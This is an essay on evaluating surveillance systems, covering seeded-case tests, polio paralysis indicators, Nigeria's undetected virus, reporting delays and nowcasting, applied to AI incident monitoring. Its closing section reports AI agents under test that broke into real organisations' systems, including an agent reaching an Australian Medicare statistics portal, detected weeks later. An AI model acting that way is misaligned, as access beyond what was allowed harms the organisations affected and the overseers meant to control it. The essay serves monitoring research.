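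Dausey, Lurie and Diamond (2005) called 19 metropolitan health departments over ten months. Only 47% of the departments returned every call within 30 minutes, and the slowest reply took about 41 hours. Replies were slowest at the end of the working day and at weekends, when they took about an hour and a half on average. The published abstract reports 150 calls and an average of 6.5 per department, which can't both be right, since 19 departments at 6.5 calls each would make about 124.

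HealthDay's *Local Health Agencies Faulted on Bioterror Response Times* (2005) reports that 91% of the agencies called back within half an hour. No whole number of agencies out of 19 comes to 91%, so the figure probably refers to calls. If so, it is roughly consistent with the 47% of departments that answered every call in time, because a department with a 91% chance of answering each call in time will answer six or seven in a row only a little over half the time. The same performance can therefore look excellent or mediocre, depending on whether the evaluator counts calls or departments with a perfect record.

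Prompt answers could also be wrong. One caller described classic symptoms of bubonic plague, and a health worker told them to "go back to sleep" because there had been no other cases. HealthDay reports that only two of the 19 agencies met all of the CDC's standards. Patrick Libbey, who led the association of county and city health officials, objected that 19 departments were too few to represent more than 2,800, and that the researchers had tested one of 65 criteria.

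RAND's *Live Operators Crucial Factor for Public Health Department Disease-Reporting Hotlines* (2008) describes a larger study, with 596 calls to a national sample of 74 departments in 2006. Only 31% of departments connected every caller to a trained official within 30 minutes, and nearly 40% had at least one call that never reached one. Overall, 545 calls (91%) eventually got through.

Thirty departments had predicted that callers would always reach an official within half an hour. Nine of them (30%) were right, about the same as the rate for all departments, so managers' confidence in their own system did not indicate how well it would perform.

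46 of the 120 eligible departments did not participate. Small departments were less likely to take part, and the most common reason for refusing was the burden on staff. A department too busy for a test call may also be slow to answer a real one, so the true figures could be worse than those from the sample.

If clinicians notify the health department about 49% of suspicious patients, and 91% of calls get through, officials would learn of about 45% of these patients. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different decades, places and diseases. A proper test would follow the same seeded cases from their arrival at the clinic to the health department's files.

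### How many seeded cases are enough

The interval formula for matched records fails when a system finds every seeded case, because it gives a sensitivity of 100% with no margin of error, even if there were only three cases. A more useful figure is the lowest sensitivity at which the system could plausibly have found them all.

If the true sensitivity is *s* and the cases are independent, the chance of finding all *n* of them is *s* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *sⁿ*. A system that catches 90% of cases has a 4.7% chance of finding 29 out of 29. An evaluator who sees 29 out of 29 can therefore reject a sensitivity of 90% or lower with 95% confidence. In general, the number needed is:

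*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*s*), rounded up

Allowing one miss requires more cases:

| Sensitivity the test can support | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

When a system misses none of its test cases, dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of the highest miss rate it could still have. A system that catches all 100 cases could still be missing up to about 3%. By this standard, the community health centres' result of 49 out of 50 supports a sensitivity of at least 90% for recognising the actors, but not 95%.

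Small tests are easy to pass. A system that misses one case in five has a 33% chance of finding all five seeded cases. Good systems can also fail strict tests. A system that catches 99% of cases will find every case in a 59-case test only 55% of the time, so a single miss in that test is weak evidence that sensitivity is below 95%. With 93 cases and one miss allowed, the same system would pass about 76% of the time.

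The calculation assumes that each seeded case is an independent trial. Fifty-nine calls to one hotline on a single Saturday mostly test whoever is on duty. When cases come in groups of size *m*, statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent cases by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how alike the results within a group are. The RAND researchers made about eight calls to each department. If ρ were 0.2, which is only a guess, their 596 calls would carry about as much information as 248 independent ones.

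An evaluator also cannot pool very different kinds of cases and then claim that the result holds for each kind. Showing 95% sensitivity separately for reports in five languages takes 59 successes in each, or 295 in all. If all 59 seeded reports are in English, the test doesn't measure sensitivity in the other four languages.

### Adding outbreaks to real data

Mock patients are expensive and cannot reproduce a city-wide outbreak, so researchers add artificial outbreaks to the records that a surveillance system analyses. They do this mainly for syndromic surveillance, which follows daily counts of complaints such as cough or diarrhoea before anyone has a diagnosis. Mandl, Reis and Cassa (2004), in *Measuring outbreak-detection performance by using controlled feature set simulations*, describe the task as finding the signal of an outbreak against the noise of ordinary illness.

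*Approaches to the evaluation of outbreak detection methods* describes an early example in which Reis and Mandl inserted 233 simulated outbreaks into an emergency department's past records. Each outbreak lasted seven days, and they began 15 days apart. The original records contained no known outbreaks, which is a sensible starting point, but if they contained one that nobody had noticed, a correct alarm would look false.

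A method that sounds an alarm every day will find every outbreak, so comparisons need to hold the false alarm rate constant. Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007), in *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, added 310 simulated outbreaks to real counts of four syndromes in the Seattle area and tested six methods at a fixed alert rate of 0.01. That is about one alert every 100 days for each syndrome, or about 15 a year for all four.

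The artificial cases also have to fit the data around them. When *An Epidemiological Network Model for Disease Outbreak Detection* added artificial visits for stomach or breathing complaints to a hospital's data, it added the same number to that hospital's total visits. Otherwise, a method that compared the two counts could have detected the mismatch between them instead of the outbreak.

Colón-González, Lake and colleagues (2018), in *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems*, tested England's national system, which draws on calls to the NHS telephone line, daytime and out-of-hours family doctors, and emergency departments. They modelled outbreaks of pandemic influenza and of cryptosporidiosis, a diarrhoeal disease that can spread through tap water. They estimated how many sick people would appear in each source and added these cases to simulated daily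 counts based on the system's past data. Varying the outbreaks, start dates and random variations produced more than 70 million test series.

The system detected every influenza pandemic. But the best source, daytime family doctors, took a median of 47 days to detect the fastest-spreading pandemics and 102 days to detect the slowest. By then, between 9,000 and 14,000 people in England would have had symptoms. For contaminated water, the same source gave quite different results in three places:

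| People exposed per day, for three days | Large city area | Rural area B | Rural area C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 850 | 14% | 63% | 62% |
| About 1,280 | 24% | 76% | 74% |
| About 8,540 | 84% | 100% | 99% |

Emergency department data detected none of the water outbreaks. Colón-González and colleagues think this is because few people go to hospital with diarrhoea. Incomplete coverage also greatly reduced detection in some places. In area B, only 7% of the out-of-hours doctors' services supplied data, and that source detected 5% of the smallest outbreaks. With complete coverage it would have detected 93%.

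These probabilities depend on an assumption about how many sick people seek help. Colón-González and colleagues assumed that 10% of people with influenza (range 5% to 30%) and 2.3% of people with cryptosporidiosis would see a daytime family doctor. They took these shares from earlier studies and expert opinion, and acknowledge that the shares are not well known. The simulation therefore tests the software thoroughly but does not test the assumptions about patients' behaviour.

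The simulation also leaves out how officials respond to alarms. Colón-González and colleagues counted an outbreak as detected when the software raised an alarm on three days in a row. In practice, staff review the alarms, and only about 0.8% lead to any public health action. Most of the rest are presumably harmless fluctuations, but the simulation can't measure how often staff would dismiss a real outbreak.

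Simulations can reveal faults in detection methods that would also matter for AI incident databases. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* compares two versions of the English system's method. The version that did not allow for a long-term trend raised many more false alarms on some data with rising counts. Entries in AI incident databases have been rising for years, so a simple alarm for unusual increases would probably go off too often.

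### Known harms of drugs

Drug safety researchers have plenty of real health records, but need to know whether a statistical method can pick out the drugs that cause harm. Two research projects, the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP) in the United States and EU-ADR in Europe, built reference sets to test this. Each set pairs drugs with medical events such as liver injury or a heart attack. Some pairs are accepted side effects, and for others experts found no evidence of a link.

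Researchers run a method on health records and see which drug-outcome pairs it flags. This is one of the few settings where they can measure specificity as well as sensitivity, because someone has listed the non-cases.

The unit here is a drug-event pair, not a patient, so a method could flag 80% of the harmful drugs even if most of the injured patients never appeared in the records. Accepted side effects also differ from undiscovered ones. Doctors may look for a side effect that is on the label, which makes it easier to find in the records, or stop giving the drug to patients at risk, which makes it harder to find. A pair on the "no link" list may also turn out to be a real harm that nobody has studied, in which case a method that flags it is wrongly scored as raising a false alarm.

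### Grading classifiers of AI incidents

A reference set for AI incidents would contain news stories or database entries that people had already sorted, so an evaluator could compare a classifier's decisions with theirs. Mengesha and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on their language model. A larger test would be harder because the cases are rare.

The model searched the AI Incident Database (AIID) for harmful chatbot conversations about suicide and found two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Checking those 14 measures predictive value. Measuring sensitivity also requires people to read entries that the model rejected. Suppose all 14 are correct and the model rejected the other 1,446 incidents in the database. If reviewers read a random 299 of the rejected incidents and found no missed matches, they still could not rule out 12 among the rest. If the model had missed 12, it would have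 found 14 of 26 matches, a sensitivity of 54%.

A small team could read all 1,446 articles, which would settle the question for this database. The OECD's monitor screens far too much news for that, so evaluators could instead concentrate on likely misses. Mengesha and colleagues had their model list partial matches, such as an adult's death in a search for cases involving teenagers, as well as full ones. Mistakes are probably more common among partial matches than among unrelated stories, such as those about share prices. Evaluators would still need to sample the remaining articles at random, because a classifier's worst misses may be stories it labels completely irrelevant.

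People also disagree about which stories count. Two careful reviewers may differ on whether a chatbot "failed to discourage" a user, so a classifier can disagree with one of them without being wrong. In a reasonable design, several people judge each entry separately, and the evaluators publish how often the reviewers agree with each other alongside how often the classifier agrees with them. If the reviewers agree with each other 85% of the time and the classifier agrees with them 84% of the time, the test can show little further improvement in the classifier.

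Companies that run chatbots use classifiers to find conversations about suicide, fraud or weapons. Their published results may include recall, another word for sensitivity. This figure depends on who wrote or chose the test conversations. Suppose 60% of harmful conversations are explicit and 40% are indirect, and a classifier catches 95% of the explicit ones and 20% of the indirect ones. Its true sensitivity is 65%. If staff write a test set in which 90% of the conversations are explicit, the company will report 87.5%, even if no one makes an error.

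Collecting test conversations from real use doesn't necessarily solve this. If the company takes them from conversations an earlier classifier flagged, the set will leave out whatever that classifier missed. User complaints also miss cases, because some people who receive dangerous advice are grateful for it. Having people label a random sample of real conversations would avoid both problems, though harmful ones may be so rare that reviewers need to read many thousands.

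Developers also plant misbehaviour by AI agents to see whether their monitoring notices it, and the same sample-size arithmetic applies.

### Replaying known incidents

An evaluator can also check whether a monitor would have caught incidents that were discovered in some other way. *Early detection of influenza outbreaks* describes how Washington DC's health department tested three detection methods, first on 970 data sets with artificial three-day outbreaks and then on outbreaks known to have occurred in the city. The artificial outbreaks provided many test cases with exact dates, and the known outbreaks let the department check whether the methods also worked on real ones.

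For the OECD's monitor, the known incidents could come from court cases or the collision reports that companies file in California. The evaluator would run the news coverage of each incident through the monitor's steps and note where it dropped out. An incident with no coverage would be missed at the start. Others might be missed because the software did not identify the story as being about AI, or because the language model labelled a real harm as a hazard. Unlike an overall percentage, this would show the OECD which step to repair.

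Replaying known incidents can make a monitor look better than it is. If the monitor uses a language model, the model may have learned about a famous incident during training, and could recognise the story of a robotaxi dragging a pedestrian more easily than a similar story from last week. Using incidents more recent than the model's training data reduces this problem. Known incidents are also likely to be easier to detect than the rest, because somebody noticed them and wrote about them. An evaluator could partly correct for this by reporting results separately for widely covered and barely covered incidents.

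Replaying known cases can test a legal definition as well as software. Mengesha and colleagues describe California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act as applying to a handful of developers, and only to catastrophic harms, security breaches and events in which people lose control of an AI system. The six individual cases among AIID's matches for 2025 would probably all fall outside these categories. If so, the law's sensitivity to this kind of harm would be zero even if every company obeyed it. Legislators had larger disasters in mind, so this isn't necessarily a flaw, but officials couldn't use the law's reports to count chatbot-related deaths.

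Planting false reports in a public database could also spread misinformation. AIID asks for a source, so a tester would have to invent a news article, and journalists or researchers might repeat the story before anyone withdrew it. A safer test would be to submit real incidents missing from the database and record how many the editors accept and how quickly. This would measure the editors' decisions well, but it would not show whether anyone would have found and submitted those incidents without the tester.

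### What seeded cases cannot reach

Drills with mock patients can't test whether infected people notice symptoms and decide to see a doctor, because the actors are instructed to go. In CDC's *Shigella* example, only 28 of the 100 infected people saw a doctor. Even if a drill showed that clinics recognise every patient who walks in, surveillance would still miss the other 72.

The corresponding gap for AI harms may be larger. Rejected credit applicants and bereaved families may not know there is anything to report, and someone who has lost savings to a cloned voice may be too ashamed to tell the police. A tester who submits a convincing report of any of these harms skips the steps where most cases are likely to be lost.

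Researchers can get some idea of these decisions by surveying people about what they would do after such a harm, or what they did after a real one. Answers to the first question are unreliable because people may overestimate their persistence, and only people who realised that something had gone wrong can answer the second. Finding harms that victims never notice requires checking a random sample of the decisions or conversations where they could occur. A successful seeded test of a reporting form shows that a report would get through if somebody sent one. If no reports arrive, the test rules out a broken form as the reason, but not the possibility that harm occurred and nobody reported it.

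## What the absence of reports can show

How many harmful events could occur without producing a single report depends on the detection probability. If each event has a chance *p* of entering the system, it has a chance 1 − *p* of staying out. Provided that events enter independently of one another, the chance that all *N* of them stay out is:

P(no reports) = (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If each event has a 5% chance of being detected, ten events would produce no reports about 60% of the time, 58 events 5.1% of the time, and 59 events 4.8% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, an evaluator who sees no reports can rule out 59 or more events, but not 58. For small detection probabilities *p*, the limit is roughly 3/*p*. The same arithmetic applies to seeded cases, except that the evaluator knows the number of cases and wants to find the sensitivity.

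| Detection probability | Most events compatible with no reports |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 4 |
| 20% | 13 |
| 5% | 58 |
| 1% | 298 |
| 0.1% | 2,994 |

An evaluator who knows only that the detection probability is between 1% and 20% has to use the limit of 298. Without any information about that probability, the evaluator can't set a limit, because the probability might be zero.

A surveillance system's sensitivity might also be zero only in some places. If a system has a 10% chance of recording each event in one half of a country and no chance in the other, its average sensitivity across the two halves is 5%, but any number of events could occur in the second half without a report.

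### A condition that should always turn up

Poliovirus paralyses one in 200 to 1,000 of the people it infects, according to *The role of genetic sequencing and analysis in the polio eradication programme*. Most of the others have mild symptoms or none. A country that reports no polio may have eliminated the virus, or its health workers may have stopped looking for cases.

To tell whether polio is absent or just unreported, health workers report every child under 15 with acute flaccid paralysis (AFP), a sudden weakness of the limbs, and laboratories test the children's stools for poliovirus. AFP has several other causes, so some children will develop it every year even where there is no poliovirus. A large district that reports no AFP at all almost certainly has a reporting problem. If it reports plenty of AFP and every test is negative, its lack of polio cases is much better evidence that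 the virus is absent.

Officials follow two main indicators. The non-polio AFP rate is the yearly number of acute flaccid paralysis (AFP) cases found not to be polio, per 100,000 children under 15. It shows whether anyone is noticing and reporting paralysed children. Stool adequacy is the share of AFP patients with two stool specimens that were taken at least 24 hours apart, within 14 days of the start of paralysis, and reached an accredited laboratory in good condition. It shows whether the laboratory had a fair chance of finding the virus.

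The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that includes WHO, CDC and UNICEF, sets the targets. GPEI's *Global Polio Surveillance Action Plan 2025–2026* (2025) has three levels:

| Level | Countries | Non-polio AFP rate | Where the target applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly sensitive | Continuously affected by poliovirus | At least 3 | Within each part of the country |
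| Very sensitive | Short outbreaks, or a high risk of one | At least 2, or 3 in an outbreak | Within each part of the country |
| Sensitive | Low risk | At least 1 | Nationally |

Stool adequacy should be at least 80% at every level, and at least 80% of reporting sites should send a weekly report even if they have seen no AFP. GPEI applies the same idea to sewage. Enteroviruses, the group that includes poliovirus, are common in the human gut, so a sewage site should find an enterovirus in at least half of its samples. If it rarely does, its failure to find poliovirus is weak evidence that the virus is absent. GPEI (2025) has since announced plans to update its surveillance guidance and cut nonessential work in lower-risk areas, so these standards may change.

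The AFP targets are minimums, not estimates of how common AFP really is. *Progress toward poliomyelitis eradication* (Whitmire, Wadood and colleagues, 2026) reports rates for 2024 of 3.6 in Kenya, 14.9 in Nigeria and 31.2 in Afghanistan. Real differences in illness probably explain only part of this range, since health workers may search harder in some countries or count milder weakness as AFP. Nobody can calculate sensitivity from a reported rate without knowing the true rate. A country that reports a rate of 4 might be finding nearly all of its AFP or only an eighth.

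A national average can also hide local failures. In 2024, 25 of the 28 countries at high risk met both targets nationally, but only 15 met them in at least 80% of their regions. In Niger, 81.8% of AFP patients had adequate specimens, but the share was below 80% in half of the regions.

### The virus that Nigeria missed

The last child known to have wild polio in Nigeria in 2014 became paralysed in July. In 2015, WHO removed Nigeria from its list of polio-endemic countries. In August and September 2016, officials reported four cases in the north-eastern state of Borno, where an armed insurgency had been under way for years.

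Poliovirus mutates as it spreads, so the differences between two samples indicate roughly how long ago they had a common ancestor. Nnadi, Damisa and colleagues (2017), in *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas*, report that the closest known relative of the new viruses was last seen in Borno in 2013. *Survey of poliovirus antibodies in Borno and Yobe States, North-Eastern Nigeria* traces the link to 2012. By either account, the virus had spread undetected for about three years or more.

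Nigeria's indicators were excellent throughout. *Profile of polio-compatible cases in Nigeria, 2006–2016* gives the national figures for 2016, and a report on Nigeria in 2017, *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication*, gives those for Borno:

| 2016 | Nigeria | Borno |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-polio AFP rate | 19.5 (target 2) | 27.0 (target 3) |
| Stool adequacy | 98% | 95% |

Borno's AFP rate was nine times its target and higher than the national rate. Yet Nnadi and colleagues say that polio workers had been unable to work effectively in about half of the state's settlements over the previous two years, and that the insurgency had destroyed nearly two-thirds of its health facilities. Polio workers did no work in areas held by insurgents.

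The 2016 rate partly reflects extra searching after a different poliovirus appeared in Borno's sewage that March. AFP cases rose from 354 in 2015 to 614 in 2016. If the number of children stayed about the same, the rate in 2015 was around 16, still five times the target.

These figures are compatible because a high rate in places that health workers can reach can offset a lack of reports elsewhere. If the AFP rate were 54 among half of Borno's children and nobody reported any cases among the other half, the state's rate would be 27. All four polio cases were detected in accessible areas, two of them in children whose families had left inaccessible areas. Insecurity may not explain all the gaps in reporting, since reviewers also found inconsistent AFP reporting in some fully accessible areas.

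Officials had some warning that the indicators could miss a gap like this. A report on Nigeria covering January 2014 to July 2015, also titled *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication*, explains that where surveillance is good, new viruses are usually more than 98.5% identical to known ones in a particular stretch of their genes. A less similar virus suggests that health workers missed the cases in between. But this check could not help during the two years when nobody found a virus to compare.

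Regional targets would not have revealed the problem either, because Borno as a whole met them. GPEI advises countries to calculate the indicators for the smallest areas that give informative results, and to map the places their workers can't reach. The map is probably more important, since even a single district can be half inaccessible.

### Calculating the chance that a disease is gone

Veterinary officials often need to show that a disease is absent, because countries that are free of it don't want to import infected animals. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues explain in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* that certainty would require testing every animal with a perfect test. Officials instead choose a design prevalence, a low level of infection that they want to be able to detect. They then calculate how likely their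 surveillance would have been to find the disease if it were present at that level.

*Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) introduced a way to do this with surveillance that doesn't rely on random sampling. For each source of evidence, the analyst draws a scenario tree of the steps between an infection and its detection, with a probability for each step. Branches can represent groups with different risks.

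Take a country with 1,000 cattle herds and a design prevalence of 1%, or ten infected herds. In a given month, suppose that an infected herd has a 50% chance of showing visible signs, the farmer a 40% chance of calling a vet, the vet a 50% chance of taking a sample and the laboratory a 90% chance of finding the infection. Multiplying these gives a 9% chance of detecting each infected herd, and the chance of detecting at least one of the ten is:

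1 − (1 − 0.09)¹⁰ = 61%

Suppose slaughterhouse tests separately have a 4.5% chance of detecting each infected herd, and so a 37% chance of detecting at least one. If the two sources are independent, the chance that both miss the disease is 0.39 × 0.63, or about 25%, so their combined sensitivity is 75%.

A month without detections should therefore increase confidence that the disease is absent, but by how much depends on the starting point. Bayes' theorem gives the updated probability:

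P(free, given no detections) = *F* / (*F* + (1 − *F*) × (1 − *S*))

Here *F* is the probability of freedom before the month's results, and *S* is the combined sensitivity. Starting from 50%, one silent month raises the probability to 80%. That figure becomes the starting point for the next month. The results are much weaker if the analyst wants to detect as few as two infected herds:

| Silent months | Probability of fewer than ten infected herds | Probability of fewer than two infected herds |
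| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 57% |
| 2 | 94% | 64% |
| 3 | 99% | 70% |

"Free" here means only that any infection is below the design prevalence. The table also assumes that nobody brings the disease back into the country and that each month adds new evidence. If some farmers never call a vet or send cattle to slaughter, another month without reports shows nothing about their herds. Martin and colleagues include ways to allow for dependence between sources and between animals, but an analyst has to know that the dependence exists.

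Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, used scenario trees to study Nigeria's two years without a reported case. For acute flaccid paralysis (AFP) surveillance, they assumed that an infection had a 0.5% chance of causing paralysis, a paralysed child had about a 90% chance of entering the system, and a laboratory had a 97% chance of finding the virus in an adequate stool specimen. If 98% of specimens were adequate, the system would detect only about one infection in 230. Sewage testing could detect infections without symptoms, but on average only 3% of a district's population lived near an active site.

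The design prevalence was one infection per 100,000 children in at least one of Nigeria's 774 districts. Nightingale and colleagues estimated that the two sources together had a 5% to 9% chance of detecting infection at that level in any month. At 7%, there would be a 19% chance of 23 months without a detection even if the virus were still spreading. If the probability of freedom from the virus was 50% at the start, it would be about 84% after those 23 months. Their own calculation, which allowed sensitivity to change and the virus to return from abroad, gave 85%, with an interval of 77% to 90%.

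The virus was still there, but an 85% estimate should be wrong about one time in seven. Nightingale and colleagues also cite an earlier model, based on data to March 2015, that was much too confident. It gave a more than 99% chance that any surviving virus would cause a detected case by the end of that year.

Nightingale and colleagues consider their result consistent with events, because 85% is below the 95% that officials might require. The same method gave 98% by August 2020, when officials certified that Nigeria was free of wild polio. Two outcomes are a weak test of the model, though, especially when the researchers already know them. With a design prevalence of one in 10,000, the estimate would have passed 95% after about a year without reports, while the virus was still circulating.

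The method also doesn't remove Borno's blind spot. Nightingale and colleagues estimated the chance that a paralysed child enters the system partly from each district's AFP rate, which remained high despite the fighting. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest using conflict data to improve the estimate.

The confidence needed to give an all-clear depends on how much damage a false one would do. Meletis and colleagues describe multiplying that damage by the chance that the all-clear is false. A 15% chance of error might be acceptable for a mild cattle disease, but not when a mistake could lead a country to stop vaccinating children against polio.

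### Silence about AI harms

Abraham and colleagues call the first of their six phases "No Evidenced Occurrence" and warn that it means "absence of evidence", not "evidence of absence". The warning is right, but the phase still groups harms that monitors would almost certainly have caught if they had occurred with harms that monitors could hardly ever catch.

In the earlier illustration, a dramatic harm had a 26% chance of becoming a database entry and a less visible one about a 0.07% chance. A lack of entries would be compatible with up to nine dramatic harms, but with up to about 4,100 less visible ones. A monitor could publish this upper limit beside the name of the phase, or state that it is unknown.

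Periods without reports are common even for a harm that certainly occurs. The AI Incident Database (AIID) recorded no self-driving incidents in 57% of the months that Abraham and colleagues studied, including months when companies reported collisions to California.

An AI monitor could use a common, well-understood failure the way polio officials use AFP. The suggestions that follow are the author's own. The failure would need to be easy to confirm and have a rate that someone can measure without the monitor. It would also have to pass through the same stages as the harm of interest, because otherwise it would test a different route.

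Invented court citations could be used to test databases that rely on the news. Chatbots sometimes make up legal cases, and lawyers have cited them in court documents. Researchers could check a random sample of court filings in several countries for invented cases and compare the results with the database. If filings in two countries contained invented cases equally often but nearly all the database's entries about them came from one country, a lack of entries about other harms in the second country would mean very little. Good coverage of invented citations would not show that a database captures other harms equally well, because an opposing lawyer or a judge has a reason to look up a citation, but often nobody has a similar reason to examine a chatbot conversation or a refused loan.

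AFP works better than that because it includes the polio cases themselves. For chatbot-linked suicides, the equivalent would be all suicides by people who had recently used a chatbot, most of which would be unrelated to the chatbot. Suppose a region has 1,000 suicides a year and 20% of people of similar ages use chatbots every week. If people who die by suicide use chatbots about as much as others, coroners should find recent use in about 200 cases. If they record it in only ten, they are probably not asking, and the absence of chatbot-linked deaths from their records doesn't show that there were none. The equivalent of stool adequacy would be the share of these cases in which investigators obtained the conversations before anyone deleted them.

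This would be intrusive for bereaved families. The figure of 200 is also only a rough expectation, because people at risk of suicide may use chatbots more or less than others. Cases would be harder to confirm than polio cases, because a laboratory can find poliovirus in a specimen, but investigators would still have to judge whether a conversation contributed to the death even after reading it.

Companies could use ordinary complaints about wrong answers to find groups of users whose reports are missing. If Portuguese speakers hold a tenth of a chatbot's conversations but send almost none of the complaints, the company is probably missing their reports of serious harm too.

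AI failures can become rarer with each new model, which is a problem for all of these checks that AFP surveillance mostly avoids. A fall in complaints or invented citations might mean better models or worse reporting. To tell which, researchers would need to keep measuring the failure in random samples, which would add to the cost.

They would also need to measure it separately for each language, product and group of users, since frequent reports from English speakers could hide silence elsewhere, as in Borno. Some people run chatbots on their own computers, where no company can see the conversations. A monitor that relied on company logs could not cover them, and its reports should list them as missing instead of counting them as silent. Figures for recent months need careful reading everywhere, because a late report looks the same as a missing one until it arrives.

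## Measuring the delay between harm and report

Before reading anything into a quiet month, an evaluator needs to know how late reports usually are. Five dates cover most harms, and an evaluator can measure the delay between any two of them:

- the event, when the harm begins
- detection, when somebody recognises it
- notification, when the responsible authority or the people affected hear about it
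- response, when somebody acts to limit the damage
- publication, when anyone can read about it

Different problems lengthen different intervals. A long time from event to detection probably means the harm is hard to see or nobody is looking for it. A long gap between detection and notification usually means the people who knew were unsure, slow or unwilling to report it. A delay before publication may be reasonable, such as while engineers fix a security hole that others could exploit.

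Each interval varies from case to case, so one average is rarely enough. Suppose that ten outbreaks reach officials after 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, 30 and 120 days. The median delay is three days and the mean is about 17, although no outbreak took close to 17 days. The median describes ordinary performance, but the two slowest reports matter more for public safety because those outbreaks had a month or more to spread. A useful evaluation therefore gives both the median and a measure of the long delays, such as the share of reports that took more than a week.

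### Delays in reporting disease

In the shigellosis study that German and colleagues cite, officials typically learned of a case 11 days after symptoms began. *Shigella* usually causes illness one to three days after infection, so it could pass through several people before anyone investigated.

A reporting delay matters less for a disease with a long incubation period, the time between infection and symptoms. Jajosky and Groseclose (2004), in *Evaluation of reporting timeliness of public health surveillance systems for infectious diseases*, analysed national data from the United States and found median delays ranging from about 12 days for meningococcal disease to about 40 for whooping cough. They also compared each delay with the disease's incubation period. Diseases with long incubation periods, such as hepatitis A, did better on this measure, since a report that takes two weeks can still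 arrive before the next round of patients falls ill. They also found that earlier evaluations had measured from different starting dates, which made the results hard to compare.

A newer target, known as 7-1-7, fixes the steps in advance. Health workers should detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the public health authority within one day of detecting it, and complete a set of early response actions within another seven days. Bochner and colleagues (2023) tested the target on 41 past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda:

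| Step | Events that met the target | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection within 7 days | 22 | 54% |
| Notification within 1 day | 29 | 71% |
| Early response within 7 days | 20 | 49% |
| All three | 11 | 27% |

Notification was the strongest of the three steps, and nearly half of the events missed the target for detection. If the steps were unrelated, about 19% of events would have met all three targets. The actual figure was 27%, which suggests that events that met one target were more likely to meet the others, though with only 41 events the difference could be chance. The test also covers only outbreaks that were eventually detected, so the table leaves out those that nobody noticed, which would have the worst possible delay.

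### Why recent counts are too low

The count for a recent period is almost always too low, because some of its reports are still on their way. Suppose that reports of a harm take up to four months to arrive. At the end of May, the file looks like this:

| Month of event | Arrived that month | One month later | Two months later | Three months later | Total so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
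| January | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| February | 44 | 33 | 22 | 11 | 110 |
| March | 36 | 27 | 18 | | 81 |
| April | 48 | 36 | | | 84 |
| May | 60 | | | | 60 |

The totals fall from 110 in February to 60 in May, but people have had four months to report February's events and only one month to report May's. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that harm almost halved.

Nowcasting estimates what the recent totals will be once all the reports are in. The rows for January and February are complete, and in both months 40% of the reports arrived in the month of the event, 70% by the end of the next month and 90% by the end of the one after. Dividing each incomplete total by the share that should have arrived gives:

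estimated total = reports so far ÷ share expected by now

The estimates are 81/0.9 = 90 for March, 84/0.7 = 120 for April and 60/0.4 = 150 for May, so the harm has been rising since March. The estimate for May, the newest month, is the least certain. If each report has an independent 40% chance of arriving in its first month, the 95% interval is about 120 to 180 for May, compared with about 84 to 96 for March.

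The method assumes that reports keep arriving at the same pace. If a new online form meant that 60% of May's reports arrived within the month, the right estimate for May would be 100 instead of 150. The percentages can also be wrong if an evaluator calculates them from recent harms. Nobody can observe a two-year delay in a harm that is one year old, so early estimates of the delay are too short, and the corrected counts remain too low.

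Nowcasting also estimates only how many reports will eventually arrive. If the system's sensitivity is 9%, those 150 reports for May represent nearly 1,700 cases.

Delay also weakens the evidence from an absence of reports. With a detection probability of 5%, an absence of reports is compatible with up to 58 events. If only 40% of eventual reports arrive in the first month, the chance that an event has produced a report by the end of that month is 2%, and the limit rises to 148 events. The simple correction of dividing the count by 40% doesn't help in a month without reports, because the result is still zero.

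### What the AI Incident Database's delays measure

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has enough dates to calculate delays. Abraham and colleagues give a mean reporting delay of 170 days for its 75 self-driving incidents. For deepfake incidents after 2021, the median was one day.

The self-driving figure is a mean and the deepfake figure is a median, so they don't show that journalists are slower to notice self-driving incidents. If 70 of the 75 self-driving incidents had reached the news after one day and the other five after about seven years, the mean would be 170 days and the median one day. The 75 incidents have 565 news reports between them, and if the mean includes follow-up articles, coverage of a trial years later would also raise it.

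Both figures measure the time from the recorded date of the event to a published report. Neither includes when a company or regulator learned of the problem, or when an AIID editor added the entry. Where AIID's editors had to use the date of the first report as the event date, the delay appears to be zero. This is probably common for deepfakes, whose makers rarely say when they posted them. Deepfake videos also do much of their harm by being widely seen, so those that reach the news tend to do so quickly. Harms that nobody reports, such as a family losing money to a cloned voice and telling no one, have no recorded delay.

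Abraham and colleagues use the estimated delays to nowcast monthly incident counts, then adjust for publicity and use. They present their results as an exploration of reporting patterns, which seems right, because correcting for delay can do little when most months have no incidents.

### Agents that left their tests

In 2026 several companies disclosed that AI agents, programs that use a language model to take actions on their own, had broken into or interfered with real organisations' computer systems. Most of the agents were being trained or tested at the time. The dates are public for many of these incidents, so the delays can be compared.

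An Australian case has the clearest dates. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into a portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending, and the government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* reports that OpenAI identified the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September by e-mailing a public mailbox. The government therefore heard 84 days after the breach. Detection took 44 to 74 of those days, depending on when in August OpenAI found the breach, and notification took the remaining 10 to 40. Meeting the 7-1-7 target would have meant notifying the government within eight days of the breach.

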